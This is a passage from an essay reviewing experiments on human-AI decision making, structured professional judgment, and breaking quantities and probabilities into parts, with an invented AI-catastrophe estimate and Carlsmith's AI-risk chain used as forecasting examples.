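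One set of experiments found both patterns with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73 percent accurate on each task. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time on their own and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81 percent of the time on their own and 90 percent with the AI, which was better than either did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong.

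Seeing a prediction doesn't necessarily teach people to use the evidence behind it. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) analyzed an experiment on spotting faked videos. A flickering face was a useful clue that the AI used well and people mostly missed. After seeing the AI's verdict, people made somewhat better use of the clue, but still much less than the AI did.

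The experiments in the 2024 review mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the review in *AutoAnalysis* with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review, and found the same pattern. People did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but in the smaller set of results where the AI was also tested alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35). Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that people add more by supplying what the AI lacks than by reviewing its answer.

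In all of these settings, someone could compare the machine's answers with the truth. A forecaster who raises a calculated 6 percent chance of AI catastrophe to 10 percent for some special reason may have found a real exception, which Meehl called a broken leg, or be making the usual mistake. Meehl's test is to count how often such exceptions turn out right, but forecasts of AI catastrophe have no outcomes to count.

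### Checklists for assessing offenders

Overruling a formula is only one way to leave a person in charge. Another is to give the person no formula, only a list of things to consider and rate. Assessments of sexual offenders are a good place to study this, because psychologists use several procedures that differ in how much they fix in advance. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2007), in *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders*, distinguish four:

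- An *empirical actuarial* scale includes items that predicted reoffending in past cases and combines them by a fixed rule.
- A *conceptual actuarial* scale also uses a fixed rule, but its developers chose the items from theory.
- In *structured professional judgment*, the evaluator rates every item on a set list and then forms an overall opinion, with no rule for getting from one to the other.
- In *unstructured judgment*, the evaluator decides both what to consider and how to combine it.

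The middle two approaches can differ very little. Evaluators using the Sexual Violence Risk-20 checklist are supposed to make a final judgment after rating its items. Researchers often skip that judgment and add up the ratings, which turns the checklist into a conceptual actuarial scale.

Hanson and Morton-Bourgon pooled 577 findings from 79 samples. They included only tests on people who had not been used to develop the procedure, and only assessments made without knowledge of who had reoffended. Actuarial scales designed for a particular outcome predicted it best, and unstructured judgment was consistently the least accurate. The accuracy of structured professional judgment varied, but on average it fell between the two. Scales with items chosen from theory did not differ significantly in accuracy from scales with items chosen from data.

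In 2009 the same researchers published an enlarged review of 118 samples. It reports accuracy as *d*, the gap between the average ratings of people who reoffended and people who didn't, measured in standard deviations. If both groups' ratings follow bell curves with equal spread, *d* also gives the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, where 50 percent would be guessing. For sexual reoffending, the averages were:

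| Procedure | *d* | Chance of ranking the pair correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Items from data, combined by rule | 0.67 | 68% |
| Items from theory, combined by rule | 0.66 | 68% |
| Set list of items, then professional judgment | 0.46 | 63% |
| Unstructured judgment | 0.42 | 62% |

The largest difference in accuracy is between the second and third rows, where a person's judgment replaces the rule. Rating a checklist before forming an opinion improved accuracy very little over unaided opinion. Choosing the items from data instead of theory made practically no difference, which fits Dawes's finding that people can be good at picking cues even when they are bad at combining them.

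These averages come from different studies of different offenders, and the one for structured professional judgment rests on only six samples, so it could easily be too low. The 2009 review also found three studies in which evaluators could adjust an actuarial score after considering other facts. The adjusted scores predicted less well than the originals in all three, much like the decisions of most bail judges.

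The advantage Viljoen and colleagues found for risk tools was also for total scores, so it supports adding up a checklist more than using one to inform an opinion.

Some clinicians prefer structured judgment for reasons other than accuracy. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon explain that these clinicians want to learn from an assessment why someone might reoffend and what could prevent it. A fixed rule can also provide some of this information if its items are meaningful, such as substance abuse or attitudes toward crime.

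### The mediating assessments protocol

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two specialists in business strategy, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, proposed a similar procedure for large one-off decisions, where no formula exists. They called it the *mediating assessments protocol* in a 2019 article, *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. The protocol treats a decision such as whether to acquire a company rather like a job interview.

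Before looking closely at the company, the decision makers list a few qualities that should determine the decision, such as the strength of its management or the value of its technology. Different people then score each quality from the evidence, working as independently as possible so that a good impression of the managers doesn't improve the score for the technology. Nobody discusses the overall decision until all the scores are in, unless someone finds a fact that rules out the deal. The decision makers then look at all the scores and use their judgment, without having to add them up.

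Kahneman, Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein refined the procedure in their 2021 book *Noise*. They recommend that assessors score the company relative to comparable ones, because people are more consistent when comparing cases than when using an abstract scale. They also recommend that board members write down their own scores before discussing each quality, and revise them afterwards.

The idea goes back to the 1950s, when Kahneman, a young lieutenant who had read Meehl, redesigned the Israeli army's interviews of recruits (*Thinking, Fast and Slow*, 2011). The old interviews had ended in an overall impression that was almost useless for predicting how soldiers would perform. Kahneman had interviewers ask factual questions about six traits and score each trait before going on to the next. The interviewers complained that he was turning them into robots, so he let them finish by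 closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving an intuitive score. The sum of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old interviews had. To Kahneman's surprise, the intuitive score predicted it just as well as the sum did.

Research on hiring supports structure in interviews more broadly. In a 2022 reanalysis of that research, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated a validity of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. But structured interviews usually differ from unstructured ones in several ways. Every candidate gets the same questions, interviewers score the answers on a set scale, and someone often adds up the scores. The comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributes.

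Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony don't offer a controlled trial of the full protocol on strategic decisions, which would be hard to run because companies make few acquisitions and the results take years to appear. They argue by analogy with interviews. The analogy is sensible but limited, because interviewers see many similar candidates and researchers can find out how those selected turned out.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

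Intelligence agencies also teach structured methods for unusual problems, and researchers have tested one of them, the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, in controlled experiments. Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency, set it out in his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. He wanted to stop analysts from settling on one explanation early and then collecting support for it.

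The analyst lists all the reasonable hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. Taking one piece of evidence at a time, the analyst marks whether it is consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, and drops evidence that fits them all equally well. The leading hypothesis is the one with the least evidence against it, rather than the most evidence for it. Heuer also has the analyst check how far the conclusion depends on a few crucial items. The analyst makes the final judgment, because Heuer did not want the table to determine it.

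Dhami, Belton and Mandel tested the technique in a 2019 study that randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not. The researchers could calculate the correct probabilities for the task. Analysts taught the technique didn't follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias toward a favored hypothesis was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

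In a 2018 study by Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, analysts who used the technique were better at judging which information was useful, but the control group's probabilities were slightly more accurate. In 2020, Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 participants a more realistic task, with evidence from sources of varying reliability. The technique again gave no advantage. In both groups, participants often gave probabilities that were inconsistent with each other and too cautious given the evidence.

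Part of the problem may be that the table's labels, "consistent" and "inconsistent", are too coarse to show how strongly each report favors one hypothesis over another. Suppose three independent reports each had a 30 percent chance of appearing if hypothesis A is true and a 50 percent chance if B is true. A fourth had a 50 percent chance under A and a 2 percent chance under B. An analyst who counts the marks finds three against A and one against B, and prefers B. But the first three reports together favor B by a factor of (50/30)³, or about 4.6, while the fourth favors A by a factor of 25. If the hypotheses were equally likely before the reports, A now has a probability of about 84 percent. An analyst who senses that the count is wrong has to rely on intuition to correct it.

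### Scoring, waiting and adding

These procedures combine up to three elements: scoring each part separately, delaying the overall judgment until the scores are in, and adding the scores by a fixed rule. The evidence is strongest for adding. In Yu and Kuncel's hiring study, psychologists scored separate dimensions before giving an overall rating, much as the mediating assessments protocol recommends. Simple sums of the same scores predicted better than the overall ratings, so the advantage came from adding the scores. The study isn't a clean test of delaying the overall judgment, though, because the psychologists had probably formed an overall impression during the interviews and exercises.

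The 2018 study of intelligence analysts supports the same conclusion. The technique for structuring the analysts' thinking didn't improve their probabilities. But Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami cut the average error by 61 percent by later adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly and then averaging them across analysts.

Scoring the parts is still necessary, because without scores there is nothing to add up. The army interviews suggest it may also improve the ratings by making people look at evidence they would otherwise skip. But scoring alone seems to do little, judging from the small gap between checklist-based opinions and unaided ones. Delaying the overall judgment has the least support. The most encouraging result is Kahneman's closed-eyes score, but his interviewers had just scored six traits, so its success could be due to the scoring as much as to the delay.

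The rules that worked here added or averaged ratings, so one bad rating among seven had a limited effect on the result. A single error matters more when probabilities are multiplied. If someone assigns 0.4 to a step whose real probability is 0.1, the final answer is four times too high, even if the other numbers are all correct.

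## Experiments on breaking an unknown quantity into factors

Multiplying estimates of a quantity's parts means that one bad estimate can distort the answer, but estimating the whole at once may be worse. Since the 1970s psychologists have tested this by asking some people to estimate an unknown quantity directly, asking others to estimate its parts, and checking both results against the correct answer. The AI argument depends on this comparison, though the experiments concern quantities such as bushels of wheat rather than probabilities of events.

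Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked students at the Wharton School, a business school, how many packs of Polaroid color film Americans used in 1970. Half of the students just gave a number. The others answered six easier questions, as in this example with invented answers:

| Question | Answer | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
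| How many people live in the United States? | 200 million | 200 million people |
| How many people are in the average family? | 4 | 50 million families |
| What share of families own a camera? | 80% | 40 million families |
| What share of those own a Polaroid? | 25% | 10 million families |
| How many packs does each Polaroid owner use in a year? | 6 | 60 million packs |
| What share of the film is color? | 80% | 48 million packs |

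The correct answer was 51 million.

### How errors combine

Decomposition can help because people often know the parts better than the whole. Few students had thought about national film sales, but most had some idea of how many people live in the country and how common cameras are.

Errors in the factors can also offset each other or compound. If one factor is 20 percent too high and another is too low by the same ratio, the product is exactly right. If both are 20 percent too high, the product is 44 percent too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

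Even independent errors cancel only partly. Suppose an estimate has *k* factors, the error in the logarithm of each has standard deviation *s*, and the errors in any two factors have a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of the error in the logarithm of the product is then

*s* × √[*k*(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)]

If an estimate multiplies four factors, each typically off by a factor of 2, the product is typically off by a factor of 4 when the errors are independent, about 9 when the correlation between them is 0.5, and 16 when they are perfectly correlated. The product is therefore usually less accurate than the individual factors, and decomposition is worthwhile only when a direct guess would be even less accurate than the product.

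### The 1975 experiment

Armstrong and his colleagues tested 151 students in three groups, randomly splitting each class between the direct and decomposed questions. Two of the researchers and another professor had written the breakdowns without knowing the correct answers. The researchers measured accuracy with an error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the correct answer divided by the smaller. The ratio is 1 for a perfect estimate and 5 for an estimate five times too high or too low. The table gives the median error ratio for direct estimates, then for decomposed estimates.

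| Quantity | Correct answer | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US families | 57 million | not asked | 1.3 → 1.3 | 1.4 → 1.2 |
| High school dropouts in a year | 2.69 million | 5.3 → 2.2 | 5.4 → 2.3 | 5.9 → 6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid color film | 51 million | 21.1 → 2.1 | 10.2 → 7.0 | 5.1 → 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced | 1.8 billion | 103.2 → 2.1 | 18.0 → 7.4 | 9.0 → 5.7 |
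| Postcards sent to a radio contest | 66.5 million | not asked | 831.3 → 147.8 | 351.0 → 184.7 |

Decomposition did worse in only one of the 13 comparisons and significantly better in nine. It generally helped most on the quantities the students knew least about. It made little difference for the number of families, which is large but was already something the students could estimate well.

The size of the benefit is much less certain. On the tobacco question, decomposition cut the median error almost 50-fold in the first group but less than twofold in the third. Each figure comes from only about 25 students, and the instructions differed. The third group had to use the full 15 minutes whichever version of the question they had, which may have improved the direct estimates. A commenter on the forum post *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* points out that breaking up a question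 makes people think about it more, so some of the apparent benefit may come from the extra thought.

The contest shows how decomposition can fail. A Philadelphia radio station offered a free concert to the high school that sent in the most handwritten postcards. If the area had about 5 million people and 350,000 high school students, the correct total is 190 cards per student, even if every student took part. Someone who doesn't imagine students writing hundreds of postcards each will badly underestimate the cards per student, even if their other estimates are sensible.

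Decomposition is still a good way to catch mistakes. The 1975 article originally gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion, and other papers repeated the misprint. Dividing that figure by 350,000 students gives an absurd 190,000 postcards each.

### Very large quantities and ordinary ones

A later paper, *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994), revealed the misprint and tested when decomposition helps. MacGregor and Armstrong expected it to help with very large numbers that people don't already know, because people have little feel for such numbers and tend to guess more familiar ones.

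MacGregor and Armstrong first reanalyzed a 1988 study by MacGregor, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic that included 16 estimation problems. On six large quantities where people's guesses varied widely, such as national gasoline and cigarette consumption, decomposition reduced the typical error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0. On five smaller quantities where people mostly agreed, such as the number of physicians, it raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3. But MacGregor and Armstrong chose the cutoffs for these groups after seeing the data, and five of the 16 problems fell into neither group.

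They then ran a new experiment with 280 people who had answered advertisements in the University of Oregon's daily newspaper. They randomly assigned participants to direct or decomposed versions of ten problems, and collected 1,078 estimates. This table gives the geometric mean of the error ratios, which is the average calculated on a logarithmic scale:

| Quantity | Correct answer | Direct | Decomposed | Significant difference? |
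|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 | Yes |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | No |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 | Yes |
| US bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 | No |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.88 | 1.70 | Yes |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 | No |
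| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 | No |
| US car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 | Yes |
| Pairs of men's pants made in a year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 | No |
| Bushels of wheat produced worldwide in a year | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 | Yes |

Decomposition improved accuracy on five of the six very large quantities and reduced it on three of the four ordinary ones. The pattern is weaker if only significant differences count. Decomposition then helped on three very large quantities and one ordinary one, and hurt on another ordinary one.

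MacGregor and Armstrong describe the result for large quantities as "approximately a 20-fold improvement in accuracy", which is misleading. For each problem they subtracted the decomposed error ratio from the direct one, and 19.78 is the median of the six differences. A fall in the error ratio from 120 to 100 would also give a difference of 20, even though the error shrank by only a sixth. Dividing the ratios gives a median improvement of about fourfold, with results ranging from 50 times better for car accidents to about 1.4 times worse for *TV Guide*. The paper's figure of a 458 percent increase in error for ordinary quantities has the same problem, and dividing those ratios gives a median increase of just under 50 percent.

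Car accidents are the most impressive success, but the figures for them are inconsistent. According to a separate table, a quarter of the decomposed estimates were at least 20 times too low (about 1.2 million or less), and another quarter were at least 2.6 times too high (about 63 million or more). Even if the other half of the estimates had been exactly right, the average error ratio would be about 2.7, not 1.86. One of the figures must be wrong, although even 2.7 would be far better than 93.33.

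Decomposition failed most clearly on the number of Argentine immigrants. The middle half of the direct guesses ran from about 2,000 to 20,000, and that of the decomposed estimates from about 4,000 to 550,000. People disagreed about each part as much as about the whole, so the parts were no easier to judge. Participants typically misjudged one part, the US population, by a factor of two, but that explains only a small part of the error ratio of 47. The other factors had to multiply to roughly 1 in 90,000 to get from about 250 million Americans to 2,800 immigrants, and people may have had trouble judging a fraction that small.

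The errors also tended to go in the same direction. More than three-quarters of the decomposed estimates for immigrants, athletic shoes and wheat were too high. Wheat was still one of the successes. The top of the middle half of the direct guesses for wheat was about 2,000 times the bottom, and decomposition cut that ratio to about eight. But most of the decomposed estimates were too high, so closer agreement among people who use the same breakdown doesn't show that they are right.

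### Ranges and calibration

A single number doesn't show how uncertain an estimate is, so some researchers ask for a range or a full probability distribution, which gives the chance that the quantity falls below each possible value. These forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, 90 percent of the correct answers fall inside people's 90 percent ranges.

In decomposition, people give a probability distribution for each factor, and a computer combines them. The resulting range can be far too narrow if the computer treats correlated errors as independent. Suppose four factors each have a 90 percent range extending from a third of the best guess to three times it, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The product's 90 percent range extends a factor of 9 either way if the errors are independent and a factor of 81 if they are perfectly correlated.

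Two 1993 studies tested calibration as well as accuracy, and their results differed. In *Divide and Conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin), decomposition improved neither, even though participants were told the US population and said the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. *The Use of Decomposition in Probability Assessments of Continuous Variables* (Hora, Dodd and Hora) found that decomposed distributions were better calibrated. Decomposed estimates were also more accurate for three quantities of at least eight digits, such as a drugstore chain's sales in Hawaii.

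MacGregor and Armstrong measured confidence more simply, by asking people for the chance that their estimate was within 10 percent of the correct answer. People were badly overconfident whether they estimated directly or used decomposition. Those who estimated directly expected to be that close 38.9 percent of the time, but were only 10.9 percent of the time. Those who used decomposition expected 32.6 percent and achieved 9.0 percent. Decomposition improved calibration slightly by making people less confident, but it did not make estimates within 10 percent more common.

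### Later experiments

Researchers often call this technique Fermi estimation, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. Experiments on it have had mixed results. *Fermi problems as tools for understanding number generation and Benford's law* describes an experiment in which participants answered the same questions with and without sub-questions. The sub-questions did not make their estimates more accurate.

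Decomposition may help groups more than it helps individuals. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, studied people who discussed general-knowledge questions in online chatrooms. In their first study, of 125 groups of four, groups that chose to break a problem down made somewhat smaller errors (correlation −0.20), although their members had been no more accurate beforehand. In a second study, of 240 people, groups told to use decomposition were more accurate than groups told to combine their initial guesses. In a third study, groups benefited more than individuals did, perhaps because members can correct each other's work on the parts.

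Multiplying the factors exactly can also remove a useful check, because a model or person who gives their own total can adjust an implausible product toward something reasonable. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) found that the average error of small language models was about 3.5 times as large when a calculator multiplied the factors they listed as when the models gave the final number themselves.

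### When to break a quantity down

MacGregor and Armstrong turned their findings into a procedure. An analyst first asks people how much they know about the quantity. If they are very uncertain, the analyst has about 20 people estimate it, and considers decomposition if the average of the highest quarter of their guesses has seven digits or more. The analyst then checks how much people disagree about the whole, about each part and about the recombined answer, and uses the direct estimate if people disagree less about that.

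The seven-digit cutoff is arbitrary because it depends on the unit of measurement. The area of the United States, for example, has more digits in acres than in square miles. It makes more sense to break a quantity down when people are very uncertain about the whole, know the parts better, and make errors in the parts that are not strongly correlated. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* also recommends breaking the same quantity down in several ways and combining the results, which should help if the breakdowns don't share mistakes.

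Confidence about the parts is a poor substitute for accurate facts about them. In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) trained people who learned to construct their own breakdowns well, but wrong facts about the parts could still seriously bias their answers. More detail isn't always better. Mosleh and Bier (1992), in *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation*, showed with worked examples that choosing the wrong level of detail can cause large errors. A 2006 review by Michael Lawrence and colleagues adds that the parts may be less familiar than the whole, and that making many judgments can tire people out.

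The evidence for these conditions comes mostly from students answering almanac questions. The students had no time for research and no special knowledge of shoe production or tobacco. Experts might make better direct estimates, which would leave less for decomposition to improve, or they might know the parts much better, which would make decomposition more useful.

MacGregor and Armstrong thought their reasoning should also apply to very small numbers, which they expected people to overestimate. Their example was an American's chance of dying from botulism in the next year, which they put at 1 in 100 million. But they didn't test any such number, and the smallest correct answer in their experiment was 3.71. The invented 6 percent chance of an AI catastrophe isn't extremely small, and an analyst can't look up any of its parts the way one can look up the US population.

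## Experiments on breaking an event's probability into steps

Forecasters can break down an event's probability much as they break down a quantity, but the result is harder to check because a single outcome can't show whether a probability was right. Researchers have run fewer experiments on breaking down probabilities than on breaking down quantities, and very few of the probability experiments test multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps, which the AI argument relies on.

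### Three ways to build a probability

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how likely a bill is to become law this year. If it has to get through several stages, the forecaster can multiply a *chain of conditional probabilities*:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given that". If the bill has a 60 percent chance of leaving committee, a 70 percent chance of passing a vote if it does, and a 90 percent chance of being signed if it passes, its chance of becoming law is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 38 percent.

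The bill's chances may also depend on who wins an election in the spring. The forecaster can then take a *weighted average over conditions*:

P(A) = P(A | B₁) × P(B₁) + P(A | B₂) × P(B₂) + …

The conditions B₁, B₂ and so on must cover every possibility without overlapping. If the bill has a 60 percent chance of passing under one party and a 20 percent chance under the other, and each party is equally likely to win the election, the bill's overall chance of passing is 40 percent.

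The forecaster might instead start from how often such bills pass and adjust for news. This method uses *odds*, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Each piece of evidence has a *likelihood ratio*, which is how probable the evidence is if the bill will pass, divided by how probable it is if the bill will fail. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio₁ × likelihood ratio₂ × …

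If a quarter of such bills pass, the prior odds are 1 to 3. If a leading senator is twice as likely to endorse a bill that goes on to pass as one that fails, an endorsement raises the odds to 2 to 3, a probability of 40 percent. With several pieces of evidence, each likelihood ratio has to take the earlier pieces into account. Forecasters often skip this step by assuming that the pieces are independent given the outcome.

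All three formulas are theorems, so any mistake comes from the numbers or from how the forecaster has described the problem. But mistakes affect their results differently. A weighted average always falls between the lowest and highest of the conditional probabilities. The result of a chain is never higher than its smallest factor and shrinks with each added step, while odds can move a long way in either direction.

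### Random error in the parts

People often give different probabilities when asked the same question twice. In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (1988), H. V. Ravinder, Don Kleinmuntz and James Dyer worked out when decomposition reduces this random variation. They expressed the random error of a combined estimate in terms of the characteristics of its parts, and compared it with the error of a direct estimate.

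A simple version of the calculation uses a weighted average over two conditions. Let *w* be the probability of one condition, and let *a* and *b* be the event's probabilities with and without it. If all three judgments have independent errors with standard deviation *s*, the variance of the combined answer is

*s*² × [*w*² + (1 − *w*)² + (*a* − *b*)² + 2*s*²]

A direct judgment with the same amount of error has a variance of *s*², so decomposition helps when the bracket is less than 1. In the following examples, every judgment, including the direct one, has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points:

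| Probability of the condition | Event's probability if it holds | Event's probability if it doesn't | Combined answer | Standard deviation of the combined answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 40% | 8.2 points |
| 90% | 60% | 20% | 56% | 10.0 points |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10.8 points |

The toss-up election helps because the errors in the two conditional judgments partly cancel. When one condition is very likely, the answer depends almost entirely on a single judgment, and the other judgment can offset little of its error. When the condition nearly settles the question, any error in the condition's probability carries over to the answer, so the forecaster has mostly replaced one hard question with another. The benefit also shrinks if both errors are in the same direction, as they would be for someone who overrates the bill's chances under both parties.

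Kleinmuntz then tested the method with Michael Fennema and Mark Peecher in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996). In two experiments, graduate business students estimated probabilities for 32 general knowledge questions, both directly and by giving probabilities conditional on a related event, which the researchers combined mathematically. The students answered the questionnaire more than once, which showed how much their answers varied. The researchers measured accuracy with a quadratic scoring rule, the family that includes the Brier score.

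The combined answers were more reliable and more accurate than the direct ones. Kleinmuntz and his colleagues say this is because combining reduced random error and made the answers less extreme. People often give probabilities too close to 0 or 100 percent on such questions, and averaging pulls those answers toward the middle.

This is good evidence that decomposition can improve probabilities as well as quantities, even with no outcome data to set the numbers, but the evidence is for weighted averages. A chain of steps doesn't pull extreme answers toward the middle, and it reduces random error less. If each of the three judgments about the bill's stages has a standard deviation of 10 points, their product has one of about 9.4. For the invented AI estimate of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6 percent, the same errors give a standard deviation of about 3 points, nearly half the estimate.

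In *Psychometric Investigations of Decomposition Methods in Subjective Probability Assessment*, a description of the research program, Kleinmuntz says that judged probabilities depend heavily on how someone asks for them. One of the program's stated aims is to find cases where decomposition may not help.

### Edwards's system for combining evidence

Experiments on the likelihood-ratio method go back further, to the 1960s, when the psychologist Ward Edwards studied how people change their minds as evidence comes in. In a typical experiment, one bag holds 70 percent red chips and 30 percent blue, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random, draws 12 chips, replacing each one, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. Most people say there is a 70 or 80 percent chance that the chips came from the mostly red bag. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue one by 3/7, so the correct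 odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is 97 percent.

In *Conservatism in human information processing*, a 1968 paper reprinted in 1982, Edwards writes that people's opinions usually change in proportion to what Bayes' rule requires, but by too little. He thought people could judge single pieces of evidence reasonably well but made errors when combining them.

Edwards, Phillips and colleagues (1968), in *Probabilistic information processing systems*, proposed a division of labor in which people estimate a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence and each pair of hypotheses, and a computer multiplies the ratios. An analyst looking at a report of troop movements would estimate how much more likely such a report is before an attack than in peacetime, but would not have to estimate how likely an attack is.

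In a simulated military setting, Edwards and his colleagues compared the system with three alternatives in which people combined the evidence themselves. Evidence that led the system to odds of 99 to 1 (99 percent) led the best alternative to odds of only a little over 4 to 1 (81 percent).

The experiment shows that the division of labor greatly affects the answer. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, which depends on whether the evidence justifies the higher odds, because an invented war, unlike a bag of chips with a known composition, has no true probabilities to compare with.

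Breaking a probability into steps may not improve the estimate if the reports it is based on overlap. Suppose the odds of an attack start at 1 to 4, and a report arrives that is three times as likely before an attack. The odds become 3 to 4, or 43 percent. If a second report only repeats the first, the odds should stay the same. A computer that treats the second report as independent multiplies by three again and gets 69 percent. People who estimate the probability in one step may avoid this mistake without noticing it, because they react less to each report.

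Edwards's subjects were too cautious, while the business students' direct answers were too extreme. Multiplying likelihood ratios tends to make forecasts more extreme, and averaging over conditions makes them more moderate. To choose between the two methods, a forecaster therefore needs to know whether their judgments are too cautious or too extreme, and that takes a record of past forecasts and outcomes.

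### When every step is a little too low

When the probabilities of the steps are multiplied, random errors partly cancel, but errors in the same direction compound. Joe Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk, for example, has six steps. If a forecaster puts each of six steps 10 percent below its true probability, such as 0.72 instead of 0.8, the product is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent, of its true value. Asking more people doesn't correct this error if they tend to err in the same direction.

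Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the misuse of such chains the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is a 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages, from an early "free-for-all" to a convention "endgame", and gave Trump at most a 50 percent chance of surviving each one. Six chances of 50 percent multiply to about 1.6 percent.

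By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets put it at 75 percent. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Multiple stage fallacy* concedes that a low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable, since Trump's nomination surprised many people. It criticizes the estimates for the later stages, because if Trump had already passed the first four, he was probably a much stronger candidate than Silver had assumed.

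An invented example shows how much this can matter. Say there is a 10 percent chance that a candidate is strong and would pass each of six stages with a probability of 95 percent. Otherwise the candidate is weak and would pass each with a probability of 40 percent. Before the race, the chance of passing any particular stage is 45.5 percent, and 0.455⁶ is 0.9 percent. The correct answer is

0.1 × 0.95⁶ + 0.9 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.077

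or 7.7 percent, almost nine times as high. After four successes, the candidate is probably strong, and the chance of passing the last two stages is 74 percent. The formula for a chain takes care of this if the forecaster enters the right conditional probabilities. Arbital argues that even people who know the rule don't adjust enough, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds less than seeing one does.

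Another mistake is to treat an optional stage as necessary. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a contested convention, so he never had to win the "endgame". Multiplying by the probability of a stage that the event can bypass makes the estimate too low, even if every number is accurate.

People also tend to avoid high probabilities. If each of six steps really has a 90 percent chance and a forecaster says 80, the product is 26 percent instead of 53. The error grows with more steps, and Arbital notes that a motivated skeptic can always find more to add. Estimates that are too close to the middle can also make the product too high. If each of the six steps really has a 20 percent chance and the forecaster says 30, the product is about 11 times what it should be.

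A forecaster can correct each of these mistakes without giving up the method, so Yudkowsky's conclusion that nobody should use this style of reasoning is too strong. Silver's forecast is also a single case, chosen because it went wrong. People who skip the steps make errors too. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) asked people directly for the probability that three independent events would all happen. That probability can't be higher than the probability of the least likely event, but fewer than half of the respondents consistently kept to that limit, and as a group they greatly overestimated the answer. Multiplying would have corrected that, at least for events whose separate probabilities people knew.

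A chain's estimate can thus be too low where a direct judgment is too high, and only comparing the two on events with known outcomes could show which error is usually larger. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, the forum post cited earlier, looked for such comparisons and found hardly any. The best evidence it quotes concerns time series. In Edmundson (1990), for example, people estimated the trend, seasonal pattern and random part of a series separately, and their combined forecasts were more accurate than forecasts of the whole series. But forecasters can look at a series' past values, and its parts are not conditional probabilities of a single event.

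A commenter on the post suggests sports betting as a counterexample, since a team's chance of winning the World Cup depends on its chances in each match. That seems a sensible use of a chain, but it is an easy case because teams play many matches and bookmakers can check their probabilities against the results. The post proposes a more direct test, in which four forecasters would spend 20 minutes on each question, using either a chain or some other method. Together they could make 70 forecasts in under six hours.

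### When a longer list raises the estimate

Listing steps that must all happen tends to lower an estimate, while listing different ways for something to happen tends to raise it. In 1978 Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied this with a *fault tree*, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. Theirs was for a car that won't start, with branches including the battery, the fuel system, the ignition and, at the end, "all other problems".

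People who saw the full tree assigned about 8 percent of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without three of the main branches. The missing causes belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47 percent, but it rose only to 14 percent. Most of the probability of the missing causes had moved to the branches that people could see, and car mechanics made much the same mistake.

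Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results in 1994 with *support theory*. In this theory, people judge descriptions of events, and each description has a certain amount of support, *s*, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

*s*(A) / [*s*(A) + *s*(B)]

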